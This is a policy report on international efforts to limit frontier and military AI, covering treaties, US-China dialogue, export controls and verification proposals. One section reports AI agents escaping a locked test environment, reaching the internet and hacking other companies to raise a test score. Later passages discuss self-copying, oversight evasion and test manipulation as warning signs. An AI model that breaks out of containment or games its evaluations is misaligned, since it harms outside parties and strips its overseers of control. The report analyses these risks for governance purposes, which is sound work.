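American support for declarations on military AI changed as well. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague. China did not endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023,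 but Russia and China have not.

### A treaty that exempts national security

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council.

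Three exemptions remove most of what concerns frontier AI and the armed forces:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

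The last exemption would cover much of the training of a new model. The convention is also looser for companies, since parties must apply its rules to public authorities but may choose other suitable measures for private firms.

The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified. Neither China nor Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, has signed. As with range-finders in the laser protocol, negotiators exempted what governments most wanted to keep. They probably had to, since European Union members also guard their control over national security.

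The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. It applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the European market, even though their governments never agreed to it. It too exempts military and national security uses, and a company can avoid it by keeping a model off that market.

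### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. In August 2025 the Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meetings are due in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

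The panel summarises research every year but may not prescribe policies, and the dialogue is a forum with no power to make rules. Both deal only with non-military AI. Even so, when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against. The vote shows that Washington objects to any UN role in AI, not only to limits on its own technology. China supported both bodies, which give it a say in AI governance and do not restrict its companies.

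### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026 the Trump administration's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described Bessent's meeting with Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first AI dialogue held within the trade talks.

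Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The governments published separate statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026". The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

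Neither government accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and in this respect the incident channel resembles the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1963. At the summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

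Expectations for the November dialogue were more specific. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue?"), from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three Chinese aims, citing people close to the negotiators. The first was to define what counts as a major risk. The second was to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. The third was to bring more countries into the discussion. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

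Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, who was there, announced an agreement on military AI the next day, but described it in two ways. In a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single soldier as its target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large attack. The wording was vaguer still in a Chinese headline carried by the news site Caixin, according to which the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

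The United States and China seem to have published no joint text that settles what the pledge means, and neither has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That same week, American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons.

It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange. But a Caixin commentary on 24 November still described the next session as scheduled for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting, a definition of a major risk or rules for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

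### Who accepted what

The table lists which major powers accepted each text. Acceptance means a signature, an endorsement or a consensus decision.

| Text | Legally binding? | Major powers that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call on military AI, 2023 | No | United States, China |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | United States |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | United States, China |
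| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | United States |
| Seoul text on military AI, 2024 | No | United States |
| General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024 | No | All three |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | United States signed but has not ratified |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, within the EU | None; applies to foreign companies in the EU market |
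| US-China statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | No | United States, China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | China |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | All three; the United States later opposed the panel's membership |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | All three |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | United States, China |
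| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Left open until the experts finish | All three |
| US-China statement on military decisions, November 2026 | No | United States, China |

None of these texts binds a major power, as the reliance version predicts for a technology that all three consider vital. The bargaining theory predicts the same, because AI is widely used and its military and civilian forms look alike. The record so far does not favor either explanation, since no government has proposed a verified limit on frontier AI to the others and been refused.

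## What the evidence implies for limits on frontier AI

Any forecast about limits on frontier AI has to rest on older cases and on how closely AI resembles them. The pessimistic forecast has three premises:

1. A binding limit needs the consent of the states that hold the technology.
2. Holders refuse limits on technologies they rely on.
3. The United States and China rely on frontier AI.

If all three premises are true, no binding limit on frontier AI will hold. Anyone who thinks a limit is possible therefore has to show that a premise is false or too broad.

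### Whose consent a limit needs

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, which supports the first premise. But a government can limit its own companies without other states' consent, and the American government has done so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted the use of finished models but left the companies free to train new ones.

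A limit on one country's companies also lasts only until a rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore needs many governments, but the United States and China could start one.

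### Bans and caps

The record supports the second premise for bans, but not for limits in general. The major powers have accepted no lasting ban on a weapon they relied on, but they accepted caps, inspections and a partial test ban while still relying on nuclear weapons. The record better fits a narrower premise that states refuse limits that take away what they rely on, but may accept limits that leave it in place and also restrain a rival.

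Much depends on what a limit on frontier AI would take away. A cap that slowed the next generation of models but let both countries keep using their present ones would resemble New START, while a rule that made them switch off their present models would resemble nuclear disarmament, which no major power has accepted.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about timing, because the superpowers agreed on caps only after each could destroy the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on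 what stability would look like. The United States and China are both still acting as though they need more AI.

### Reliance on models that do not exist yet

The first argument for the third premise is economic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of 30 trillion dollars as it prepared to sell shares. Such figures are sales talk, but no one has ever made a comparable claim for a weapon. The ten largest military spenders together spent about 2 trillion dollars in 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention could leave civilian chemistry alone because a factory can make fertiliser without making nerve gas. But the same general-purpose AI model may write software for a bank and find flaws in an enemy's network, so a cap on training also affects civilian uses.

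Biotechnology's civilian value has already helped keep inspectors out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information.

However, the limits under discussion mostly concern future models. American policy on autonomous weapons suggests that governments do rely on weapons they expect to need, and both governments expect to need better AI. That expectation is weakest for systems that far exceed human ability. Nobody has such a system, and some of the people trying to build one doubt they could control it.

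### When a technology endangers its holder

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

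Older weapons also endangered their owners, and fear of accidents helped persuade the superpowers to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. But a warhead does harm only if someone launches or mishandles it, while an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm the country that built it as easily as any other.

An example with invented numbers shows how the danger of losing control of AI changes the incentives to race. Suppose a government values a lead in AI at 10, would lose 10 by falling behind, and counts losing control of AI as a loss of 1,000. If its rival holds back, racing gains it 10 but raises the chance of losing control by two percentage points, an expected loss of 20. If its rival races, joining in avoids a loss of 10 and raises that chance by only half a percentage point, an expected loss of 5. The government's best choice is to do whatever its rival does.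 It should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too.

If the government instead believes that racing adds only half a point of risk in either case, racing is its better choice whatever the rival does, and only a deal that punished cheating could restrain the government. Evidence of danger therefore makes a limit easier to keep, but only if both governments believe the evidence and each knows that the other does.

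Governments do not agree on the size of the danger. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 suggests that worry has grown somewhat since, but a channel requires little of either government.

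### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hatz collects objections from critics of the nuclear analogy, who point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about AI's risks, whereas the destructive power of the atomic bomb was clear after 1945.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI and may undervalue national interests. Talks take years, so the technology may have changed before diplomats finish. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) likewise warns that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

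Verification is the most serious difference. INF inspectors could identify a banned missile by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent test that could show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers studying models' internal workings have not reached results that all experts would accept.

This objection defeats a treaty that requires each side's models to be safe, because no test for that exists, but not one that limits how much computing power each side uses for training. Enforcing that limit would need inspectors to count and watch physical chips, which is much closer to counting missiles. Hatz also defends the comparison, arguing that a failed nuclear policy can teach something about AI even if the technologies are different.

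### Companies that ask for limits

Many of the people who build frontier AI have asked for limits on it, whereas biotechnology firms resisted limits. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. The letter asked for a way for governments to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

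In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

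Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use could not. He would rather let courts hold developers liable for defective products (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

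A law that applied only above a certain amount of computing power would answer much of the complaint about cost, because small custom models would be exempt. But it would not address the risks of small models, which also worry safety advocates. Liability is a poor substitute for an international limit. An American court can make an American company pay after an accident, but it cannot reassure the US government about a laboratory in China, and damages are little use if the harm is irreversible.

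Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the leader of the race set its pace. This objection is reasonable, since a rule that kept companies in their current positions would benefit whoever is ahead. Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. The delay therefore does not seem to have hurt it much with investors.

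None of these requests has become law. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Mutual limits with inspection

The United States and China could cap their own AI development and inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did under the INF and New START treaties. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed plan of this kind. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could do smaller runs freely, and everyone could go on using existing models. The upper threshold is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations.

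Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and a United Nations (2025) paper on verifying frontier AI says that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The parties would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

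Better training methods would steadily weaken these rules. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that trend to a model that initially needs 10²⁴ operations, assuming each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Years after the limits take effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips | Rule in the draft |
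|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | Banned above this size |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days | Approval and monitoring |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | Approval and monitoring |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days | None |

Within five years, a small company could do what the treaty was written to prevent without being observed. The parties could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They admit that governments could abuse such powers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more dangerously.

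The draft may also be going out of date. It relies on controlling training. Its drafters say that if someone trains an AI that can largely automate AI research, governments will also have to control the use of finished models, which would require much more invasive inspection. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world may be approaching AI development with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

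Nuclear inspections have worked better than critics of verification suggest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans. Weaker early systems did fail, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. Every strong system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the superpowers let inspectors check medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

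Baker concludes that chip inspections could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments first develop methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price and start a small system that they can expand. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors should be able to detect cheating while learning little else. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify agreements on AI, but expects detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political difficulty. The employees' letter proposes no mutual limits, but it is a first step towards them because it asks for this kind of preparation.

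A pact could also do without a fixed cap. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would lead them to slow or pause specified work. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, lists signs such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and aims instead to make cheating so risky and expensive that each government is better off complying.

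This requires less of both governments than MIRI's draft, and it suits rivals who share only a fear of catastrophe. The hard part is deciding when a warning sign has appeared. Satellites can count missile silos, but a government that measures its own laboratories' dependence on AI has a strong incentive to report a low number. Test results are little more reliable if the model is trying to manipulate the test. The evaluators Amodei wants inside American companies would learn a lot, but, as Wagman notes, they would not reassure Beijing.

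### Denying the technology to others

States that lead in a technology can keep it from other states without their consent, which is the clearest exception to the first premise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear exporters' control lists are the precedent. For AI, the obvious thing to withhold is chips.

Chinese developers had got around earlier American export controls by renting computing power in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects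 the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely.

Denial can therefore slow a rival, but it places no limit on the country doing the denying. It also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because a rival can do more each year with the chips it has. Secrecy about methods may not help much either. Hatz cites Toby Ord's history of the Manhattan Project, in which Ord concludes from Soviet spying that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime security.

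The greater drawback may be political. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls would be useful leverage if American negotiators offered to relax them in return for inspections. If they refuse to discuss the controls, Beijing may see any cap as a way to make the American lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for a similar reason.

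A fairer version would offer something to the states it excludes. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, combines domestic regulation, wide sharing of AI's benefits and restrictions on states that stay out. Wasil and colleagues found that the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites also reward members with help in peaceful uses. MIRI's draft would also deny chips to outsiders, but only after the United States and China had limited themselves, which the five nuclear powers never did. Other governments would still have reason to resent an executive council that begins with two members.

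### A treaty without the United States and China

Governments that want strict limits could write them without the states that hold the technology, as they did for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They would have public support. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

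Membership in a treaty limiting frontier AI would change little by itself, because most of the companies developing it work in countries that would not join. The treaty would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine treaty, since many members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, while few states outside the United States and China have frontier AI to give up.

A treaty of the willing could still have two practical effects. Members could keep non-compliant models out of their markets, as the EU AI Act already does, and foreign companies might change their products rather than lose the customers. Members could also refuse to host laboratories that moved abroad to escape limits at home. This refusal would matter most if Washington and Beijing had already reached a deal, since MIRI's drafters expect such a deal to fail without enforcement elsewhere. Members would not gain control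 of the chips, because Taiwan, where TSMC is based, depends on American protection and is unlikely to defy Washington.

Britain has chosen another route. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 includes all three major powers, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block the compact. The compact would rest on four principles: people can see when AI goes wrong and step in, developers tell the public about risks, independent experts check them, and AI serves good purposes. Britain has not said whether it would be binding, and the principles are general enough for governments to accept without changing much.

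### An early ban on a narrow capability

Governments could ban something no army or company yet depends on, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. Wagman's list of things neither Washington nor Beijing wants is a good source of candidates. It includes AI systems that copy themselves without permission, evade human oversight, speed up the development of their own successors, or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks.

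Proposed limits on frontier AI differ in how much governments and companies would have to give up. No government or company has a known plan that requires an AI to copy itself across the internet against its owner's wishes. The major powers would give up almost nothing by banning such a system, so they might well accept a ban, and Downs and colleagues would call it shallow. It might still help, because governments would have agreed in advance that an escape is a shared emergency, not just an embarrassment to the country where it started.

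AI that improves its successors is different because companies want it. Amodei's waiting period is a mild limit on it. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, which Parekh observes is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. Even a company that believes in the rule is reluctant to follow it in full while its competitors do not. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold.

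Every version has a difficulty that the laser negotiators did not face. Engineers have to design a weapon to blind people, but an AI model may gain a dangerous ability during training without anyone intending it. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when this will happen. A ban on designing a capability could therefore miss the cases that matter most. A rule against a practice, such as letting models run AI research without people reviewing each stage, would be clearer, but only someone inside the laboratory could tell whether staff were following it.

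It may already be too late for an easy ban on self-improving AI. Governments let the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lapse once aircraft became useful, and AI that does AI research is already useful to the leading companies.
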